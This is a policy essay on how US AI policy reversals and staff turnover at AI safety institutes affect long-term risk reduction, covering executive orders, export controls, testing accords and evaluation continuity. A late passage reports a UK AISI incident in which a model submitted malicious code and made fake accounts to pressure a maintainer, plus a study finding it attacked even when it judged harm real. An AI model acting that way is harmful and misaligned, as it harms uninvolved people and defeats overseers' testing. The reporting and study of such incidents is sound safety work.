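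A short appointment offers less pay than a company and less security than a civil service career, so its main attraction is a known period of useful work. The dismissals of February 2025 cut that period short for some people, reportedly including Presidential Innovation Fellows, who come for only a year. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's AI office under Biden, predicted that many specialists would now hesitate to work in government. Kupor says the turmoil has not hurt recruitment, and about 6,000 people had applied to Tech Force by early 2026. In the same year, FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reported 17 new fellows, two of them at NIST. But most Tech Force applicants are at the start of their careers, so their applications are weak evidence of whether experienced AI researchers, who have more to give up, would also come.

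## The revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, included the drive that brought about 250 AI specialists into the American government. The order lasted 448 days, less than a two-year term in the Tech Force. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and sixteen months later signed an order that restored some of the oversight in a weaker form. Biden's order specified what each agency and company had to do and by when, so readers can check what became of each part.

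### What Biden ordered

The order's most demanding part applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition (Federal Register, 2023) covered models that were very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards against such uses.

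Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from these companies. The reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order let the government demand information but gave it no power to stop a release.

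Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days.

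Real training runs are slower, but anyone with a reportable cluster could produce a reportable model within weeks, so the government would have known about the cluster before the model existed. At full speed, the same cluster would reach the reporting threshold for biological models in 17 minutes. Biden evidently wanted reports on much smaller projects in biology.

Most of the other instructions were for federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on testing AI and on developing it securely. The Energy Department had to plan tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI there every year. The White House budget office wrote memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI. The Commerce Department had to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report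 foreign customers who trained large models. Biden based this requirement on an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, and Biden had kept.

The deadlines for the guidance, tools and proposed regulations had passed by the end of July 2024, almost six months before the revocation, so agencies had time to finish their one-time tasks. Recurring tasks, such as collecting reports on each new model, would continue only if the next president wanted them.

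### How Trump ended it

Trump revoked the AI order together with 77 other orders and memoranda in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025), which lists it as the 59th item. In the opening section, he attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but gives no reason for revoking the AI order. Biden had used several of the other listed orders to revoke orders of Trump's.

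Trump also told the directors of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which gave the review of the AI order to three different officials: his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. They had to look for anything that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) describes the old policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" but does not explain how any of them held innovation back.

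Because the review came after the revocation, an official partway through a task under the 2023 order knew that its original authority was gone, but might have had to wait weeks to learn whether to continue. Most of what happened next was less drastic than a reader would expect from the titles of the two orders.

| Part of the policy | On Biden's last day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on models and red-team tests | Required by the order; Commerce had proposed a regulation but not finished it | Stopped |
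| Reports on large computing clusters | The same | Stopped |
| Hiring drive | About 250 hired, 500 more planned | Stopped; most recruits reportedly left within months |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Complete since July 2024 | Still available |
| Budget office memoranda on using and buying AI | In force | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| Extra checks on risky government uses of AI | In force | Kept, with a narrower definition of risky |
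| Chief AI officers in agencies | In post | Kept |
| Inventories of how agencies use AI | Published yearly | Kept, but the central public catalogue disappeared |
| Agreements to test companies' models | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, and expanded in 2026 |

The policies that survived either suited the new administration or did not depend on the order. Trump wanted agencies to use more AI, so he had a use for chief AI officers. The testing agreements were voluntary, and companies could keep to them whoever was president. The reporting duties did not survive because they depended on the order and did not suit the new administration.

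### A closer look at the parts that were rewritten

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared federal agencies' inventories of their AI uses from before and after the 2025 change of president. Trump created the inventories in a 2020 executive order and Biden expanded them, so they have continued through two changes of party. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times as many as in 2023.

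Biden's officials required extra checks on any system that affected people's rights or safety and could "control or significantly influence" a decision. Trump's officials required them only where the system's output was "the principal basis" for a decision. A tool that ranks threats for FBI agents to review might well influence their decisions without being the principal basis for them. The share of uses that agencies flagged as risky fell from 16.5 percent to 12.3 percent.

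Not all of this fall came from the new wording. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the two years. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024. They then removed the flag from 32, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department, and added it to eight others, which left 183 flagged, a drop of 12 percent. If the same had happened across the whole inventory and nothing else had changed, the flagged share would have fallen to about 14.6 percent. The rest of the drop probably came from new uses, many of them routine office tasks.

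By this measure, most of Biden's risk policy for government systems survived, at least on paper. But Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing their risks. Brookings gives no equivalent figure for the Biden years, so the missing information may have nothing to do with the reversal.

The loss of the public catalogue is harder to defend. AI.gov used to list each agency's chief AI officer, compliance plans and uses of AI. It now carries speeches, fact sheets and executive actions, and anyone who wants the old overview has to assemble it agency by agency. Keeping the catalogue would have cost little, and the administration could still have changed its policies. But the records had problems before Trump returned. The combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identification numbers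 that would have let researchers follow a system from one year to the next.

### What it takes to undo a policy

An executive order is the easiest of these instruments to undo, because a president needs only to sign another one. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied how long executive orders last and found that presidents are more likely to revoke those of predecessors whose views differ from their own. Trump's first list of revocations fits this pattern, but it included only 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 41 percent, so most survived the first day.

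A budget office memorandum takes somewhat more work to discard. Agencies need some instructions on buying and using AI, so the office had to write new ones before it could discard the old. It published them on 3 April 2025, 70 days after Order 14179 and ten days late. Officials who write a replacement must read the original, and they may find that they want to keep much of it.

To repeal a regulation, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that can survive a challenge in court. Under Trump's Order 14179, agencies that could not rescind a measure immediately had to propose rescinding it and, in the meantime, grant every exemption the law permitted. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring AI developers to submit reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. If it had, the new administration would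 have had to explain publicly why it no longer wanted the reports in order to repeal the requirement.

A federal statute is the hardest to undo, because Congress has to pass a new law and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of both chambers override his veto. The legal definition of artificial intelligence comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Trump used that definition in Order 14179 and again in September 2026, when he told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The statute is still in force, and Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of that part of the US Code, records the revocation of Order 14110 in a note beneath it.

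Presidents cannot repeal state laws either, though they can put pressure on states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money for states whose laws he considered onerous. The following May, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

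### Reversals on chip exports

A regulation protects a policy only if the government is willing to enforce it. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a regulation that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's officials announced that they would repeal it and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the formal repeal was no longer urgent.

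Trump's administration has also reversed itself. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits. In July it said it would allow those sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there. All three decisions came within one presidential term, though a government negotiating with China may have reasons to change its terms quickly.

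Congress may now write some of the limits into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill, after criticism of how the administration had policed sales to China. A statute would be harder to trade away in a negotiation. Its supporters would see this as a benefit, though a president might disagree.

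### Federal oversight returns in part

In late May 2026 the White House abruptly postponed the signing of a new order on advanced AI, to which it had already invited technology executives. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The official text of Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens with praise for Trump's removal of the constraints Biden had placed on AI developers, then sets up a new way for the government to examine their models.

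The NSA uses the classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies before they offer the government up to 30 days of early access. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing scheme. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

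Trump's AI cybersecurity order was his first executive order to deal directly with testing models before their release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with such testing, but CAISI had kept its own testing agreements with companies and expanded them only weeks earlier. The order involved NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as one of the bodies to consult.

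On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will oversee them all. The accord is also voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

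Arnold & Porter warns that regulators could treat a broken public commitment, even a voluntary one, as a deceptive practice or a misleading statement to investors. Contracts and insurance policies may also come to require what the accord describes, even from companies that did not sign it. Parts of the accord could then outlast the president who signed it, because private parties would be enforcing them for their own reasons.

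The order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" came on the same day. For most purposes it changed only the wording, since Trump gave the new term the old one's definition from the 2020 statute. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that agencies do not have to revise existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. Federal records will therefore use one term up to September 2026 and another afterwards, and a future official who searches for only one will miss the records that use the other. Trump's science adviser also had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower one, existing laws could apply to different products.

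On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* says the group has no stated role in enforcing the accord. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the group has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI, including how companies might report hacks and other incidents.

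After the task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" for the board committee to meet by the same date, which is a looser promise than the others.

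### What had to be rebuilt

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Those whose hacking ability passes a level set by the NSA | Frontier models |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, hacking, influence operations, self-replication | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models gaining unintended access |
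| What companies do | Report to the government, compulsorily | Offer access before release, voluntarily | Monitor and audit themselves, voluntarily |
| Who gets the results | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies | The company's board |

Trump revoked the first order 498 days before he signed Order 14409, a gap slightly longer than the first order had lasted. In that time the government lost its legal basis for demanding information about models before their release, and it has not regained one. It had to negotiate a substitute with the companies and decide again which models deserved attention and who in government should examine them.

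CAISI's staff had kept working, so the government still had the technical skill to test models, and part of the rebuilding was a choice. Trump gave the central role to the NSA, which is used to handling secrets and knows a great deal about hacking. Its testers may well be better at this job. But CAISI already had agreements with the companies and a scale for comparing models, and the people running the new process have to work out how to use them or create their own.

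Some of what the government rebuilt is probably an improvement. The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it gets rougher as methods improve. Anthropic's safety policy gives an example in which developers become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only

10²⁶ / 3³ = 3.7 × 10²⁴

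three years later, far below the threshold. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to keep its criteria up to date, so officials might have fixed this. Testing what a model can do avoids the problem, at least for the one kind of danger that the new order covers.

On the other hand, the old reporting duty began during development, while the new access period is tied to a release. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly involved a research model that the company used only internally. Under Order 14110, OpenAI would have had to report its safety tests of that model if it was large enough. Under Order 14409, a company can ask about a model still in development, but the 30-day access period never starts if the company doesn't plan to release the model. A report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI itself was not monitoring the model, but it would have given officials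 a reason to ask about the model.

It is difficult to say how much the government lost when the reports stopped, because they were confidential. There appears to be no public evaluation of whether officials acted on anything they learned from them. Some of the people who would know have also left. David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, was one of the three advisers Trump told to review Biden's policy, and his time-limited appointment has since run out. Clayton is expected to take over his role in the White House. The new task force could save time by starting from the risk assessments that agencies wrote under Order 14110, if it can find them.

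The revoked order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has already returned in the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill applies to developers who train models above that threshold and covers audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published a revised outline in November under which stricter state laws would remain in force. A number in a revoked order is much easier to recover than an official's working relationship with a company, because anyone drafting a bill can look it up, but it is less clear that this number is still the right one.

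### The democratic case for reversal

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Policy is expected to change when voters elect a new president. Biden had also acted without Congress, and a president who creates a policy by executive order has little ground to object when a successor ends it the same way. If new presidents could not revoke such orders, voters would be stuck with the choices of people they had removed.

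The 2023 order may also have been a mistake. Biden used a law about industrial production for national defence to make software companies hand over test results, when the dangers he had in mind were still mostly predictions. Reporting took work, even if only a few companies had to do it, and nobody had shown that it made anyone safer. Fifteen months was too short to find out, but supporters of any new policy can keep asking for more time.

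There is also a practical argument for speed, since a president who spends six months reviewing a policy gives officials who like it that long to entrench it. Trump's advisers believed that regulation was slowing an industry in which the United States was competing with China. If they were right, a long review would itself have done harm.

These arguments justify ending the reporting duty, but they are a weaker defence of how Trump ended it. He could have signed the order of 23 January on his first day and left the old one in force for the 60 days that his budget office needed for its memoranda anyway. That would have kept his promise to voters and let his advisers read the reports before giving them up. No voter asked for the removal of the catalogue on AI.gov, either. Even a legitimate change of government can do harm when staff are replaced. In Brazil, Akhtari and colleagues found that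 a change of party lowered test scores in the schools where new mayors replaced the staff, though voters had every right to elect those mayors.

Elections also do not explain reversals within a single administration. The president elected in 2024 restricted the H20 and then allowed it, and his officials told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations that his action plan had called for. There may have been good reasons for both changes.

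Voters may be changing their minds. In an exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Data centres were a large part of this, so the result doesn't simply show support for testing models. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override his veto. These rules make a new AI law hard to pass, though they would also make it hard for the next president to undo.

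## How churn affects risk reduction that takes years

Some work to reduce AI risk takes longer than the appointments and policies it depends on. A government institute can test a new model in about a week, but nine countries and the European Union took 20 months to finish their first joint guidance on how to run such tests. Nobody has measured how churn affects such long-term work. The best causal study of turnover, from Brazilian schools, could use regular test scores to measure the effects.

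The alternative is to trace how churn would cause harm and look for evidence of each step. Officials may neglect projects that will outlast their time in office. Companies may delay complying with rules they expect to be dropped, and gaps in measurement may hide a rising risk. Foreign governments may stop relying on promises from an office whose policy could soon change.

### Projects that outlast the people in charge

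An official who expects to leave in a few months will get credit only for results that appear before then. In AI testing, quick and slow results come from different kinds of work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which it tests whether models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. Chris Fall was at the American institute for three months. If he had ordered such a network on his first day, it would not have been ready until two months after he left, and his successor might have cancelled it before then. In his three months, his staff could have finished a dozen week-long evaluations. Even a director who didn't care about credit could prefer the evaluations, because a half-built network is of no use.

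Some evidence for this incentive comes from companies. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991) that chief executives tended to spend less on research and development in their last years in office. The cuts were smaller when executives owned more of the company's shares, and so had a reason to care about profits after they left. But later studies have had mixed results, and the head of an institute has no bonus tied to annual profits.

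In the one AI case that can be checked, a slow project survived a change of director. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute began building a series of harder networks after April 2026, when a model first completed an earlier and easier one. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. Construction took five months, so it must have overlapped with the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July and its change of director in August. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was probably in charge when the work began and had left before anyone saw a result. UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, so it may not have had to choose between quick work and slow work. For now, no evidence from AI institutes supports the claim that short terms in office deprive slow projects of resources. The claim rests on sound reasoning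 and disputed evidence from companies.

### Rules that companies expect to disappear

Suppose that complying with a new rule costs a company C, which it cannot recover, and that the government will repeal the rule before enforcing it with probability p. If the company waits and the rule survives, it pays C plus a penalty L for being late. Waiting is cheaper on average if

(1 − p)(C + L) < C, or L < pC/(1 − p).

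Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $10 million. If the chance of repeal is 10 percent, a penalty for delay of just over $1.1 million is enough to make the company comply at once. At 50 percent, the penalty must be $10 million, and at 80 percent, $40 million. A government can therefore weaken a rule without changing its text, simply by giving companies reason to think it will be repealed.

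Economists have found this kind of waiting in ordinary investment. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook, 2012) compared companies across countries and found that they invested 4.8 percent less on average in years with a national election. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion, 2016) used an index based on newspaper coverage and found that American companies invested less when policy was more uncertain. The effect was stronger for companies that would have found it harder to recover their money, as the formula would predict. This result is harder to interpret than the one about elections, because uncertainty often rises when the economy is doing badly, while many elections take place on dates fixed in advance.

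The clearest case in AI policy is the chip export limit that Trump's officials abandoned two days before companies had to start complying. Companies that had prepared early wasted part of the money they spent on it, and would have lost nothing by waiting. Companies presumably noticed this, but there seems to be no public evidence that a frontier AI company has delayed a safety measure because it expected a rule to be repealed.

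The effect is weaker at frontier companies than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, these companies want to know what their own models can do, so they would pay for many of the tests anyway, and complying adds little cost. The delays should mostly affect work that only a regulator needs, such as reports in a prescribed form. Second, rules can come back. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which revives President Biden's computing threshold, a company that has kept its old reporting system will have a head start. The research makes it likely that policy churn delays some compliance, but 4.8 percent is a modest effect. There is also little compliance to delay, because most of what the American government now asks of AI companies is voluntary.

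### Gaps in the measurements

An institute that tests the best available model every four months might find that some dangerous ability doubles between tests, growing eightfold in a year. If the institute had skipped the two tests in the middle of the year, it would still find eightfold growth, but it couldn't tell a steady rise from eight months of no change followed by an eightfold jump. Officials who assumed a steady rise would expect the ability to double over the next four months, while those who assumed a jump might fear another eightfold increase.

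Staff turnover can make a series of test results hard to compare even if none are missing, because new staff often improve the test. A different result could then come from either the model or the test. Testers can address this by running an older model on the new test, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Since all three were tested on the same network, the difference must come mainly from the models.

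The details that make two results comparable are easy to lose. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. If a new team fixed the router without noting the change and the next model took longer, AI progress would appear to have slowed. The same article gives the median time for a successful run as 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models always passed the test, so an institute that recorded only passes and failures would have missed that the newer one was almost three times as fast.

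Some series of evaluations have been interrupted. CAISI published no evaluations after July 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, which it had always done before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. NIST also runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations that helps it develop ways to measure AI. In 2026 it dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and announced it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the consortium's "previous incarnation". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that this was the first news of the consortium in some time and that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. Outsiders cannot tell how long the group was inactive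 or what it had learned before then.

A gap in a series of measurements necessarily loses information, but it is harder to show that a gap has led anyone to misjudge a risk. CAISI may have kept testing in private, and the public always had some measurements because METR, UK AISI and the companies have their own series. But the companies' series are the most complete, and the companies have the most obvious interest in the results.

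### Promises between governments

When it was founded in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results, and share its tools with countries at all levels of development. Its members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The United States chaired the network, represented by Elizabeth Kelly of the American institute.

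Kelly left her institute eleven weeks later. The United States remained the chair country but sent nobody to replace her, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In July 2025 the members elected Ilott, whom they knew, for a term due to start in November, nine months after Kelly had left. By the time they met in San Diego in early December, Ilott had been promoted out of the British institute and Beaumont was its interim director. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* quotes Beaumont and calls Britain the "Network Coordinator", but does not mention Ilott or a chair.

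The network also changed its name. At the July meeting, the Americans wanted to replace "Safety" in the name with "Standards" and the British with "Security", to match the new names of their own institutes. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "Safety". In December the members settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

This renaming came with a narrower agenda. In their 2024 founding statement, the members took it for granted that their purpose was to understand risks and reduce harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego talks published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, nearly all about method, such as setting a clear objective, making results repeatable, reporting uncertainty and testing in several languages. It lists as an open question whether an evaluation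 should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm.

Whether or not the other members came to trust American promises less, they didn't leave. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists all ten members, including the United States, at a July 2026 meeting in Seoul that coincided with the completion of their first guidance document. The narrower agenda may be a sign that members now promise one another less, but it may also be why the network survived, because hardly any new government will object to better measurement.

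The British had more reason for doubt that autumn. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released several new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official called this standing policy for every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The models had been on sale for almost three weeks by then, so the reversal came too late for the institute to test them before release.

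British officials told the *Financial Times* that they were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States. Protectionism is a different complaint from unreliability, because a partner that always puts its own interests first is at least predictable. Britain also has not visibly given up on the arrangement. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra that same autumn with the model's safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

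A joint promise becomes more fragile as more parties join it. If each of ten offices has a 90 percent chance of keeping its mandate for another year, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten keep theirs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes for a global agreement on AI while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its negotiators will have to consider this risk. But the idea that partners already give less weight to American promises is mostly inference. The documented facts are an empty chair, a new agenda and a request that lasted a few weeks, and none of them shows that a partner planned differently as a result.

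### How far AI moves during a term of office

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the models improve. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. UK AISI and Anthropic have both put the recent doubling time at about four months, although UK AISI used a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time. At that rate, the time horizon grows in m months by a factor of

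2^(m/4).

METR's longer trend, from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, which gives a more cautious figure.

| Period | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall's directorship of the American institute | 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| From Kelly's departure to the planned start of Ilott's term as chair | 9 | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
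| A one-year appointment | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Biden's executive order (448 days) | 15 | 13-fold | 4.3-fold |
| From the network's founding to its first guidance | 20 | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| A two-year term | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| A presidential term | 48 | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

If models could do one-hour tasks when Fall arrived, they could do tasks of an hour and forty minutes when he left. Over a two-year term, the length of task they could do would grow from one hour to 64, more than a week and a half of full-time work. A tester who returned to an AI institute after two years would find models doing a different kind of work, whereas an army officer who returned to Vietnam after the same interval found a war he would have recognised.

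These figures call for considerable caution. Most people would not trust a model with a job it fails half the time. METR's tasks come mainly from software and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have reached that range, so nobody can currently say whether the four-month trend continues. Most importantly, a task that takes eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. Any exponential produces very large numbers if extended far enough, so the bottom row should not be read as a forecast.

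### Whether old knowledge expires anyway

The same figures support the best argument against worrying about institutional memory. If models change this quickly, much of what long-serving staff know will be useless within a year or two, and an institute may gain more from people who have just worked with the newest models. The British government's security experts seem to accept the premise. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations after the Zero Energy results to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, including some that were eleven months old, as probably out of date.

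Tests can age quickly. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest network, and a model solved it "the first time we used it", as The Straits Times quotes the institute. On the trend of task length doubling every four months, it would have grown 2.4-fold in that time. A director who had preferred quick evaluations would have had a reasonable case. Still, models did original security research on the network that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier tests, and the institute intends to use it on other companies' models.

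It is possible to grant the objection nearly everything and see what follows. Suppose that a tester learns about current models at a steady rate and that half of this knowledge becomes useless every four months. After m months she has

1 − 2^(−m/4)

of the most she could ever have, which is 41 percent after three months, 88 percent after a year and 98 percent after two. On these assumptions someone who has been at an institute for ten years knows hardly more about current models than someone who has been there for two. That is a good defence of two-year contracts. It doesn't help the three-month directorship, since a director who learned at the same rate would leave with less than half of what there was to know.

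In March's simulation, newcomers also helped when reality kept changing, but every belief was equally likely to go out of date. In AI testing, some knowledge goes out of date much faster than the rest. Test results for a particular model lose most of their value when the company replaces it. Knowledge about why a test was misleading, what a company promised or how an accident happened can stay useful through many generations of models.

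UK AISI had an accident of its own in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) describes the incident as serious, although it caused no harm outside the institute.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation in a safe form and ran it again to test whether the model's behaviour could be explained by a belief that everything was part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though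 less often. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

That advice will still be useful when nobody runs Mythos 5 any more. A tester who joins next year and knows the latest models well could easily see a model attack a simulated victim, read in its reasoning that the victim was simulated, and conclude that there was nothing to worry about. She would be repeating a mistake her institute had already learned about. The investigation came out in October, two months after UK AISI changed directors, and it required people who still knew how the original evaluation worked or had records good enough to rebuild it.

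Knowing what companies have promised stays useful for a similar reason. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's new director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". How reliable those arrangements are depends on what the companies agreed to, with whom, and what they have done in the past. A recent hire from an AI company may know better than anyone else at the institute how to test Mythos 5.1, but she would still need to find out whether Anthropic had promised to provide it.

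Much of this lasting knowledge can be written down, as UK AISI did in its published account of the July incident, so keeping it does not necessarily require staff to stay for ten years. The objection is right about most of what a tester uses day to day, but wrong about a smaller body of knowledge that an institute rarely needs and that a newcomer may not know to ask about.

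## Ways to keep knowledge and policy in place

An institute whose staff keep changing still has to pass on what it knows about past mistakes, promises and the reasons for decisions. The most direct way is to keep some people in their posts for longer, which the United States tried in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### Longer tours and repeat tours

In May 1967 the United States put its civilian and military pacification work in South Vietnam under one organisation, Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS), first headed by Robert Komer. By 1969 CORDS had about 7,600 advisers, most of them soldiers. Its civilians commonly served for eighteen months or more, and the Army eventually trained selected senior province and district advisers in Vietnamese and gave them longer tours too. When arrivals are staggered, lengthening tours from twelve months to eighteen raises the average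 time advisers have already spent in the country from six months to nine.

Some people stayed much longer. John Paul Vann, the critic of one-year tours, returned to Vietnam as a civilian in 1965 and worked there until his death in 1972. CORDS also handed over its top job with unusual care. William Colby, a former head of the CIA's Saigon station, arrived in early 1968 as Komer's deputy and replaced him that November, so he had months to watch Komer do the job.

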